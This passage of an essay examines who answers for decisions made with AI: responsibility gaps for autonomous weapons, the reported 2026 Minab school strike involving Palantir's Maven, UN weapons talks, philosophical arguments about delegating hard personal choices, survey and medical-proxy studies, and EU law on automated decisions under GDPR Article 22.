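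In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could stand trial in the pilot's place:

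- **The programmer.** If she warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk by using it. And the more the machine learns for itself, the less its choices come from her.
- **The commander.** An officer answers for a shell that goes astray because he ordered someone to fire it at a target. If the machine picks the targets, his order no longer settles who dies, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame him for a choice he neither made nor foresaw.
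- **The machine.** Holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

Sparrow adds a premise from just war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how people may fight. The premise is that killing in war is permissible only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He concludes that armies may not use these weapons. He thinks we owe it even to our enemies to treat their lives as important enough for someone to answer for ending them.

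The step about the commander is the weakest in Sparrow's argument. The officer could not predict this attack, but he may have known that attacks of this kind would happen. Suppose tests show that the aircraft misreads a surrender on one mission in fifty. The officer doesn't know which mission it will be, but he knowingly takes the risk each time, so he is to blame for the result, just as a driver who shuts his eyes for ten seconds is to blame for whatever he hits.

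A responsibility gap remains if nobody could have known even how often the machine would make mistakes. Matthias's learning machines come close to this, because they may have changed since they were last tested. An army can largely avoid the problem by freezing the software before use and retesting it after each change. If it neglects to do so, someone is to blame for that neglect.

### Do the gaps exist, and do they matter?

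In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to say when they occur. He argues that this becomes unclear once we exclude the implausible cases. For instance, it would be odd if a commander were responsible for firing a crude rocket into a town but not for releasing an equally unpredictable robot there, just because the robot is more intelligent.

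Königs also doubts that responsibility gaps would be as bad as people fear. One fear is that manufacturers and armies will grow careless if nobody can blame them, but a law could give them a reason to be careful by making them pay for damage whether or not they were at fault. Such a law would work better for a car company than for an army at war, since few courts can make a state pay the families of people it has bombed abroad.

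The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related difficulty that John Danaher called the *retribution gap*. People want to punish someone for a terrible harm, even if nobody deserves punishment. In an army, they may choose to punish a junior officer who was at a screen.

Thomas Simpson and Müller accept Sparrow's starting point in just war theory but reject his conclusion. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) compares weapons to bridges. Suppose engineers build a bridge to withstand all but a once-in-500-years storm, and such a storm destroys it and kills people. Nobody is at fault if the standard was reasonable and the bridge met it. Simpson and Müller think some robots' mistakes could be like this. Their moral test is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, which roughly requires that it expose civilians to no more risk than human soldiers would. They conclude that governments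 have a duty to regulate how companies design and make these weapons.

The comparison with a bridge overlooks who bears the risk in war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the risk theorist Sven Ove Hansson, who asks who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides. People who drive over a bridge benefit from it and can usually vote for those who set its safety standard, while civilians in an enemy country bear the risk of a weapon without benefiting from it or having such a vote.

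The overall risk to civilians can rise even if each strike is less risky. Say human soldiers hit civilians by mistake in one strike out of 50, and robots in one out of 100. If an army would make 200 strikes with soldiers but 1,000 with robots, because robots are cheap, switching to robots raises the number of mistakes from four to ten. Simpson and Müller's condition is more convincing if it applies to the whole campaign.

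Danaher himself later argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns choices in which every option wrongs somebody. If a hospital has one ventilator and two dying patients, whoever chooses between them may feel guilty for years despite having chosen as well as anyone could. Letting a machine choose would spare people this burden, though Danaher treats it as one way of coping among several, each with its own drawbacks. The case for it is much weaker in war, where the burden is useful because it gives a commander who finds it hard to order a killing a reason to look for an alternative.

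### Control without approving every shot

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to close the gap by defining what campaigners and diplomats call *meaningful human control*. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
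- **Tracing.** For any outcome, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles may satisfy both if it reliably ignores airliners and the captain knows its limits when she switches it on. An officer who approves targets by clicking through a list of coordinates may not meet either condition, because his approval doesn't depend on what is at those coordinates and he may have no idea how the software chose them.

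The conditions are hard to apply. An army can test whether a weapon ignores airliners, but it can't test how the weapon responds to every fact that might matter in a town. To meet the tracing condition, an army may be tempted to appoint a "responsible officer" for each system without giving her time to learn how it works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not accept this, since they require actual understanding, but an inspector could verify a name on a form much more easily than an officer's understanding.

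### Could killer robots be good news?

In their 2014 memo, Müller and Simpson said that autonomous weapons might reduce suffering in war. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016), Müller argued that they probably would, and that they would make it easier to hold people to account for war crimes, since machines can keep records. He didn't expect them to make war more likely than remote-controlled weapons do, because those already let one side kill without risking its own soldiers.

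The 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people, supports part of his case. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members believed it was diving towards them. An automated system might have held fire. The recordings also allowed investigators to reconstruct the mistake, but the navy court-martialled nobody and later decorated the captain, so good records are not enough for accountability.

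Müller is comparing two kinds of war, and there is little evidence yet about one of them. He is more cautious in his encyclopedia entry, where he suggests that the main threat from autonomous weapons lies outside conventional war, in conflicts between unequal sides and in use by criminals and other non-state groups.

The entry also treats compliance with the laws of war as more of a technical issue now. This is plausible for the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, since better sensors might help with that. But those laws also forbid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage. Better sensors won't settle whether destroying a bridge is worth the deaths of the civilians crossing it, because that is a value judgment.

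Some philosophers think that killing by machine would be wrong even if it saved lives. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) imagine a man who enlists because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, but who shoots only legitimate targets. Many people would object to sending him into battle. His conduct is faultless, so the objection must be to his reasons. A machine cannot act for the right reasons either, so they conclude that there is something wrong with sending one into battle.

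But a hateful soldier has bad reasons for killing, whereas a machine, like a bullet, has none, and the officer who sends it may have good ones. The objection must also be strong enough to justify any extra deaths caused by using human soldiers instead. If soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a battle and machines would kill 60, choosing soldiers would mean accepting 40 more civilian deaths so that the killing would have better motives.

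Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified, just as a trial without a judge would not be a trial. Others argue that such a killing violates the target's dignity. Both arguments also count against much ordinary warfare, since a gunner shelling a map reference doesn't consider whether killing each person there is justified. They are strongest against machines that select individual people to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban those machines and unpredictable autonomous weapons, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

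### What is known about Minab

In the most notorious recent case, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The strike did not involve an autonomous weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. O'Connor reports 156, including 120 children, and Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), published in March, reports at least 168.

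The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from anonymous officials, who told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by then.

The officials said the mistake began with an outdated record. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

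Staff fed that classification into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines data from more than 150 sources. Military Times reports that Maven classifies targets and recommends weapons, and that it used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The Minab site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials said that preparing target lists now took minutes instead of hours, and that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work said Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

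Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, has said that people made the final decisions about what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the strike by itself. Military Times reports that former military officials blamed people rather than AI because people had supplied the outdated data.

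If these accounts are right, there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. Anyone who compared the record with a recent photograph could have found the error, without having to predict what a learning machine would do. There are too many candidates for blame, including those who maintained the database, the planners who shortened the time for checks, the staff who trusted Maven, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90 per cent. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*, in which each person contributed something and can point to somebody who contributed more.

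International law provides a partial answer, because a state can be responsible even if no one has identified a guilty official. United Nations investigators reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this went beyond negligence. They found reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The investigators' report is not binding, but prosecutors could use it as evidence.

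Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions identify what went wrong better than asking whether a human approved the strike. Tracking failed because the decision did not respond to the most important fact about the building. Tracing may have failed too, because some of the people using Maven apparently misunderstood what it checked. The Minab strike also gives reason to doubt Müller's hope that machines will make it easier to hold people accountable. The military presumably has detailed records of how the site passed through Maven, but the families cannot use them while the Pentagon withholds them.

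### More than 1,000 targets in a day

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Officers may have spent longer than that on each target, since planners can prepare targets in advance and many officers can work at once. If one officer spends half an hour reviewing each target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, which 63 officers could cover in an eight-hour day. The American military can spare that many officers, so a hurried review is its leaders' choice.

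The staffing of the civilian-protection team at Central Command, which ran the attack, suggests such a choice. The Los Angeles Times reports that the team had shrunk from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, ten people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in just over six working days, but one person would have needed about 63 days. Nobody from the civilian-protection teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine in recent years but not compulsory, and officials don't know whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

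A few extra minutes would have done little to help an officer who could see only the database entry, which listed the site as military. He needed independent information, such as a new satellite image or the school's website. A person who approves a target can fairly be held responsible for it only if she had access to the facts that should have made her refuse. Otherwise, investigators can use her approval mainly to identify whom to question.

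Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets and that a flaw in such a system can easily cause outsized harm. Another former adviser, Larry Lewis, thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He is right that an army can't learn from mistakes it doesn't look for. But these checks come too late for the people killed by the first mistake, so they cannot replace verifying targets beforehand.

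The number of targets reached 13,000 within a month. By July, according to sources O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. Planners usually attack the most valuable targets first, so the military advantage of each further strike tends to fall while the danger to people nearby does not. Approval standards should therefore become stricter as a campaign goes on, but software that keeps supplying new targets at the same speed encourages looser approval.

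### The weapons talks

A treaty banning autonomous weapons might not have applied to Minab, because Maven recommended the target and people approved it. A rule discussed at the United Nations in 2026 came closer to covering such cases, since it would have required people to review targets selected by AI. The United States and Russia forced its removal from a draft in September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report. The draft also lost its wording on traceability. It kept general references to human control and judgement, but the two deletions make it harder to check whether anyone follows that principle.

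The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its parties met in Geneva in November for a review conference, where seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the prohibitions had gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

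The parties now have two years to work out an instrument by consensus. An expert group will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty remained possible. Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, thinks the agreement gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rule. Both can be right, because a binding treaty is still possible but any party can block it.

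Governments with advanced weapons disagree about a treaty. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays a *Guardian* report that more than 100 states wanted a new law and that China, Iran and Ukraine were at least open to one. Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. A treaty made outside the convention could pass without Russia's consent but would not bind Russia.

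American policy does not require a person to approve every strike. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and leaves commanders and designers to work out what is appropriate. The Pentagon was revising the directive in September, according to IANS. At the end of that month, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and other autonomous systems across the military (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). An internal memo has since set deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

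The Government Accountability Office looked at how the Pentagon follows its 2021 guidelines for responsible AI. In October it published answers from officials in charge of ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people and had hired three.

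## Which decisions about one's own life should one keep?

Someone who chooses a job, a home or a medical treatment decides mainly for herself. She can't complain that a stranger judged her without due respect, and no official has to answer to her for the result. Most of the reasons for keeping public decisions with people therefore don't apply to private ones. She may still lose something by letting a machine choose for her, even if it chooses well.

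### Trifles and weighty matters

High stakes are not always a reason to keep a decision. People willingly let machines trade shares and drive cars, even though they could lose their savings or their lives if the machine makes a mistake. If the machine is the better driver, the danger is a reason to let it drive. This is a problem for the natural rule that Kozlovski (2023) considers first in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, which is to hand over trivial decisions and keep important ones. Under that rule, software could pick the toothpaste and the lunch, while people would decide where to live and whom to marry.

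Kozlovski also rejects the proposal that people should keep personal decisions and hand over impersonal ones. If there were a correct answer to which job suits someone best, and a machine could find it, it would be absurd to ignore the answer because the choice is personal. Some impersonal questions may also have no correct answer, such as whether scarce medical care should go to the people who are worst off or to those who would benefit most. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, Kozlovski concludes that the division should depend on whether a question has a correct answer.

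### Options on a par

People usually assume that if two options can be compared, one is better or they are equally good. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that there is another possibility. Her simplest example is a choice of dessert:

1. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and finds neither tastier than the other.
2. She adds whipped cream to the pie, which makes it tastier than before.
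3. She still doesn't find the pie tastier than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the cream would have put the pie ahead.
5. So neither was tastier, and they weren't equally tasty either.

Chang says that such options are *on a par*. They differ a great deal in kind but are roughly as good as each other overall, so the difference between them is real but favours neither. She matches each way of comparing two options with a way of choosing between them:

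| How the options compare | How to choose |
|---|---|
| One is better | Take the better one |
| They are equally good | Pick either, for instance by tossing a coin |
| They are on a par | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| They cannot be compared | Select one arbitrarily, without guidance from reason |

Her main example is a choice between a career in law, which offers financial security, and one in philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary at the law firm would settle the choice, but it does not. More research won't settle it either if the person already knows what each career is like.

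She can commit to financial security, which gives her a reason to become a lawyer that she did not have before. Someone else with the same talents and offers might commit to intellectual excitement, and would then have most reason to become a philosopher. Chang thinks people partly make themselves who they are through such commitments. They can also drift, for example by taking the career that will please their parents. Chang accepts that drifting is rational, but in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) she says it "would be a shame".

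If drifting is rational, Kozlovski goes too far in warning that people who delegate hard choices would become marionettes, because following a machine's suggestion is one way to drift. By Chang's account, options can also be on a par in minor choices, such as those between hairstyles or toasters, and nobody has time to commit to an option in every one of these. When options are on a par, a machine has no best answer to find, but that doesn't settle which choices a person should keep. It is sensible for her to keep the ones she wants her life to express.

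### What a career forecast leaves open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asks what will happen when algorithms know us better than we know ourselves. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang imagines an app that reports how often people with a similar psychological profile succeeded in each of two careers. Suppose a more advanced app predicts that a student's satisfaction in ten years will be 7.8 out of 10 as a lawyer and 7.6 as a philosopher.

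The forecast would be very useful if the scores were 8 and 3, because she would learn that the choice wasn't hard. With scores of 7.8 and 7.6, it helps her much less. A single number already includes a judgement about how much excitement is worth giving up for security, and that is what she was trying to decide. The app might also reverse its advice if the philosophy job paid another 500 euros a year, although she would hardly change her life for that amount.

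Her satisfaction may also depend on the commitment. A philosopher who has decided that ideas matter more to her than money may be content with a salary that would have annoyed her as a lawyer. A very good app might predict which career she will commit to, but she would still have to make the commitment. If Chang is right, even an algorithm with complete information about the student could not determine which career is better for her, because that isn't settled until she commits to one.

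Chang expects machines that choose for people to spread and does not want to ban them. She wants designers to make them recognise hard choices and pass these to the person concerned. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can neither identify nor resolve such choices because they are built as optimisers, and that in many settings putting a human in the loop isn't enough. When a student is choosing between two careers, a language model can at least write that they are good in different ways and prompt her to say what she cares about. She can test whether its advice deserves any weight by changing one salary slightly and asking again.

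### If nothing is on a par

Other philosophers agree that some choices are hard but explain the difficulty differently, and their explanations have different consequences for delegation.

On one view, one career is better for the student, and she doesn't know which. If so, a good forecaster could help her a great deal, and a perfect one could decide for her. Chang replies that people have authority over what tastes better to them now, so ignorance can't explain the dessert case. This reply is convincing for desserts but less so for careers, because a student of twenty doesn't know how she will feel about legal work at forty. In some career choices that seem to involve parity, one option may be better, and a good forecast could identify it.

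John Broome and others explain hard choices by indeterminacy. "A better career" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that there is no fact about which career it fits. Joseph Raz holds that some options can't be compared at all. The dessert argument is consistent with his view, because it shows only that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. Raz himself used a version of it to argue for incomparability.

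Chang objects that, on either view, people may choose a career by tossing a coin, which seems wrong. Her opponents can answer that it seems wrong only because people hope more thought will reveal a reason to prefer one option. The disagreement matters for delegation because if people may let a coin decide, they may also let an app decide. Even then, the student might do better to choose for herself. If she chose philosophy for the sake of ideas, she can remember that reason when money is short, whereas if she followed the app, she has only its score to go by. That is a psychological claim and would need evidence.

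### One tie-breaker for everyone

An app also differs from a coin in that it may give everyone the same answer. Suppose 100,000 people are torn between living in the city and in the country. If each tosses a coin, about 50,000 will move to the city. If they all ask the same model, and it slightly favours cities, nearly all of them may move there. The advice isn't bad for any one of them, but together their moves would drive up rents and empty the villages.

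Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this danger a monoculture of advice. They cite Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that widespread reliance on one algorithm can leave people worse off overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each decision-maker alone. Experiments offer some evidence of convergence in creative work, finding that generative AI can improve one person's output while making different people's output more alike.

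The effect could also reinforce itself, because developers train later models on data from people who followed earlier models' advice. In the example, a new model would learn that most people prefer cities. Filtering machine-written text out of the training data would not correct this, since the people really did move.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno count a person as delegating only if she bases an important decision on a model's answer without much checking, comparing or thinking for herself. They concede that nobody yet knows how common this is, because most studies measure what people intend or say they do. Personalised systems, different models and sceptical users could weaken the convergence. A model's advice can also make people's lives more varied. For example, a pupil whose relatives all work in the same factory may hear from a chatbot about careers that nobody at home would have mentioned.

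### Less harm or more agency?

So far the machine has had no advantage in the hard cases. Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, asks what people should do if machines became better than them at high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. Letting the machines decide would reduce harm in the world, but people might stop being *moral agents*, who act and answer for what they do, and become only *moral patients*, whose welfare matters but who leave the acting to others.

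Berber takes this fear from John Danaher, who argued in 2019 that people who merely accept a machine's recommendations exercise very little agency. They may be glad to give up that agency, because hard decisions bring stress, guilt and blame. Danaher later welcomed some relief from these burdens in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*.

Berber compares the dilemma to the old theological question of why a perfect God would allow evil. One answer is that God gave people free will because its value outweighs the evil they do with it. Anyone who accepts that answer has some reason to reject a world in which machines decide and people do less harm. Berber says the comparison isn't exact, because people who stopped making decisions would still have free will and could start again.

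Berber says people could respond by accepting the machines' decisions, no longer using the machines, or taking their advice but keeping the final say. The last option is the most attractive in theory, but it may be too slow in an emergency. A person who overrules a more accurate machine also risks greater blame if she is wrong, so she may defer to it even when she disagrees. Berber therefore suggests weighing the gain against the loss for each use. There is a precedent for handing over decisions, since people have long left their disputes to courts instead of taking justice into their own hands, and they regard this as progress.

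The answer should also depend on who suffers the harm. Suppose a doctor's decisions would harm five patients in a hundred and a machine's would harm two. If the hospital keeps the doctor in charge to preserve her moral agency, three more patients in every hundred will be harmed, and it would be hard to justify that to them. When a patient insists on choosing her own treatment, any resulting harm falls mostly on her. Moral agency is therefore a much better reason to keep decisions about one's own life than to keep decisions about other people's.

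Deciding separately about each use of software also has a drawback. Someone might reasonably let software choose her investments, her diet, her holidays, her news and her replies to friends, and then find that she decides very little. She would have to review these choices together from time to time, because she could not see from any single one how much she had handed over.

### Moral skill

Berber's point that people could start deciding again holds only if they still know how. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor described the danger of *moral deskilling*, the loss of skill at making moral decisions. She compared it with what happened to machinists, whose craft lost its economic value when factories automated their work. Brian Patrick Green, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, applies her idea to AI that makes decisions for people. He argues that they would lose their moral skill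 through lack of practice unless they made an effort to keep it.

Someone who has a language model write all her apologies may give her friends better ones than before, but she gets less practice in working out what she did wrong and why it hurt. She will need that skill when a friend is crying in front of her.

The scholar Charles Ess is pessimistic about 2035 because he thinks language models undermine people's opportunities to acquire and practise virtues. His claim is hard to test because researchers can't count tact or courage the way they count the polyps a doctor finds with the software switched off, and even the polyp results conflict. Vallor also acknowledged that technology could improve moral skills, for instance if a program prompted the user to consider what the friend might be feeling instead of writing the apology.

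If moral skill depends on practice, it matters when in life a person delegates. An adult who has written many difficult letters can probably leave some to a machine without much loss. A teenager who has never had to refuse a friend would lose more by having a machine write the refusal, even if its wording were kinder.

### What people want to hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person judged nine of the survey's 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task in the scenario they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

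Respondents wanted an automated system to do the entire task in 15.0 per cent of the answers and none of it in 16.0 per cent. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average answer was highest for travel, at 2.40, and communication, at 2.37. It was lowest for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51, where 31.8 per cent of the answers were "none". Opinions on personal finance were divided: 18.7 per cent wanted no automation and 17.0 per cent wanted full automation. In private life both groups can have what they want, whereas a state has to settle on one rule for everyone.

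People who trusted the AI more wanted to delegate more to it. Those who feared that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate somewhat less. But after controlling for other factors, people who thought a task affected their long-term well-being or identity were no less willing to delegate it.

That seems to be weak evidence against the idea that people want to keep the choices that make them who they are. The question combined identity with well-being, and someone who cares about her well-being may want the better decision-maker to choose. The scenarios also covered tasks such as booking travel and adjusting the heating, not choices of career or partner. And the respondents were unusually friendly to AI, since 62 per cent had a positive view of it and more than half used language models every day.

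Asking people how much of a task they want to hand over can also confuse wanting less work with wanting the system to decide. One travel program might compare 200 flights and fill in every form but let the traveller choose the destination. Another might choose the destination and leave her to fill in the forms. The first program does far more of the work, but the traveller still decides where to go.

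Respondents who wanted any automation also described how the AI should do the task. In 66.2 per cent of the usable descriptions they asked for help, such as suggestions or reminders, and in 48.0 per cent they asked the AI to carry out the task. About a quarter included both. One respondent wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming" it.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Their figures support the first part of this conclusion better than the second, because only 8.8 per cent of the descriptions explicitly included a right to review, approve or override. Some people who didn't mention this right may have taken it for granted. A designer can't tell which people did, so an agent should ask before doing anything the user can't easily undo.

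### Speaking for a patient

Some people can't make their own decisions because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. In *advance care planning*, people record which treatments they would want in that situation. Relatives often have to speak for them anyway, and studies have found that relatives misstate the patient's wishes in about a third of cases.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could take on this role. Fifteen adults in Singapore, all over 40, told a program based on GPT-4o what they valued and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then imagined themselves in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. Each time, they decided whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart, and then saw the program's recommendation.

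They accepted the program's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. In nine of those cases they had just chosen differently and changed their minds after seeing the recommendation, so the program matched their own choices in only 56 cases, about 75 per cent. The lower figure is the relevant one for a proxy, because an unconscious patient can't be persuaded afterwards.

Even 75 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. A fixed rule that called for resuscitation in the first two situations but not in the last three, regardless of the participant, would have matched 53 of the 75 choices. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but the comparison suggests that the program captured little about how participants differed. The program's score also can't be fairly compared with that of relatives, who may be recalling a conversation from years ago, because the program had received the participant's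 values minutes earlier.

Several participants valued the program most as a way to find out what they thought. One said it gave her words for what she was feeling, and another felt that it was training her instead of her training it. Others wanted it to defend their wishes against relatives or doctors. Some would let it speak for them only if a person approved the decision. One complained that it was too agreeable, a serious fault in a program meant to help people examine their values.

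Patients who have someone they trust may not need a machine to decide for them. But six of the fifteen participants could not name such a person, and their alternative to a program may be a stranger. Trusted relatives can also fail. One man said his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else. A program that reminded him of her wish might have helped them both without making the decision.

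## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

In private life, people can usually choose what to hand over to a machine, but not when a bank, a benefits office or a health insurer uses one to decide about them. Legislators have therefore tried to determine which of these decisions a person must make. *Germany*, a chapter on automated administration (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), quotes the 1947 constitution of the state of Bremen: "Man outranks technology and machines". Officials need a more specific rule, and legislators have mostly looked at how seriously a decision affects the person, whether the law leaves room for discretion, whether somebody supervises the machine, or whether the decision belongs to a licensed profession.

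### Serious effects

In 1978 France forbade its courts to base a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. The European Union adopted a broader rule in 1995 and carried most of it over into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, while rejecting a job application can matter just as much to the applicant without changing their legal rights.

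Palmiotto reports that European regulators treat this right as a ban, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. Many people couldn't invoke it because they never learn that software rejected them. She traces the rule to a fear that full automation could harm human dignity and let decision-makers abdicate responsibility.

The GDPR allows three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
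2. EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. It may use data such as religion or ethnic origin in an automated decision only with the person's explicit consent or for a substantial public interest.

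The second exception covers Dutch parking fines, because Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions that a legal duty or public task requires, as long as they do not use profiling (automatically assessing someone's characteristics or behaviour). Looking up a number plate is not profiling. This exception gives legislatures wide freedom, because the minimum safeguards for contracts and consent do not apply to it. A parliament could authorise automated benefit debts and choose other safeguards, although courts could still strike the law down on human-rights grounds, as happened with SyRI.

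### When a score is the decision

The word "solely" is the weak point of Article 22, since an organisation can try to avoid the ban by having an employee sign each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A person whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it merely supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court rejected this argument in four steps:

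1. "Decision" is a broad term, which can include calculating a score.
2. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case.
3. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lose their protection. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score that it had not calculated.
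4. Calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite the objection that the judgment replaces a clear question, whether a person took part, with an uncertain one whose answer may be hard to prove. Proof can indeed be difficult. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores and 30 of 1,000 with high ones. The bank probably relies on the score, but the applicants with low scores may also have had low incomes, which an employee checked separately. But the old question was clear only because it ignored what the person did.

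Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of which of her data the assessment had used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs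 the secret against the customer's right.

This judgment partly meets the moral demand for reasons, because the explanation must describe the procedure that actually produced the result. But the company does not have to justify that procedure to the customer.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, says the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. The new text would have replaced people's right not to be subject to such decisions with a rule allowing organisations to make them only in the three exceptional cases.

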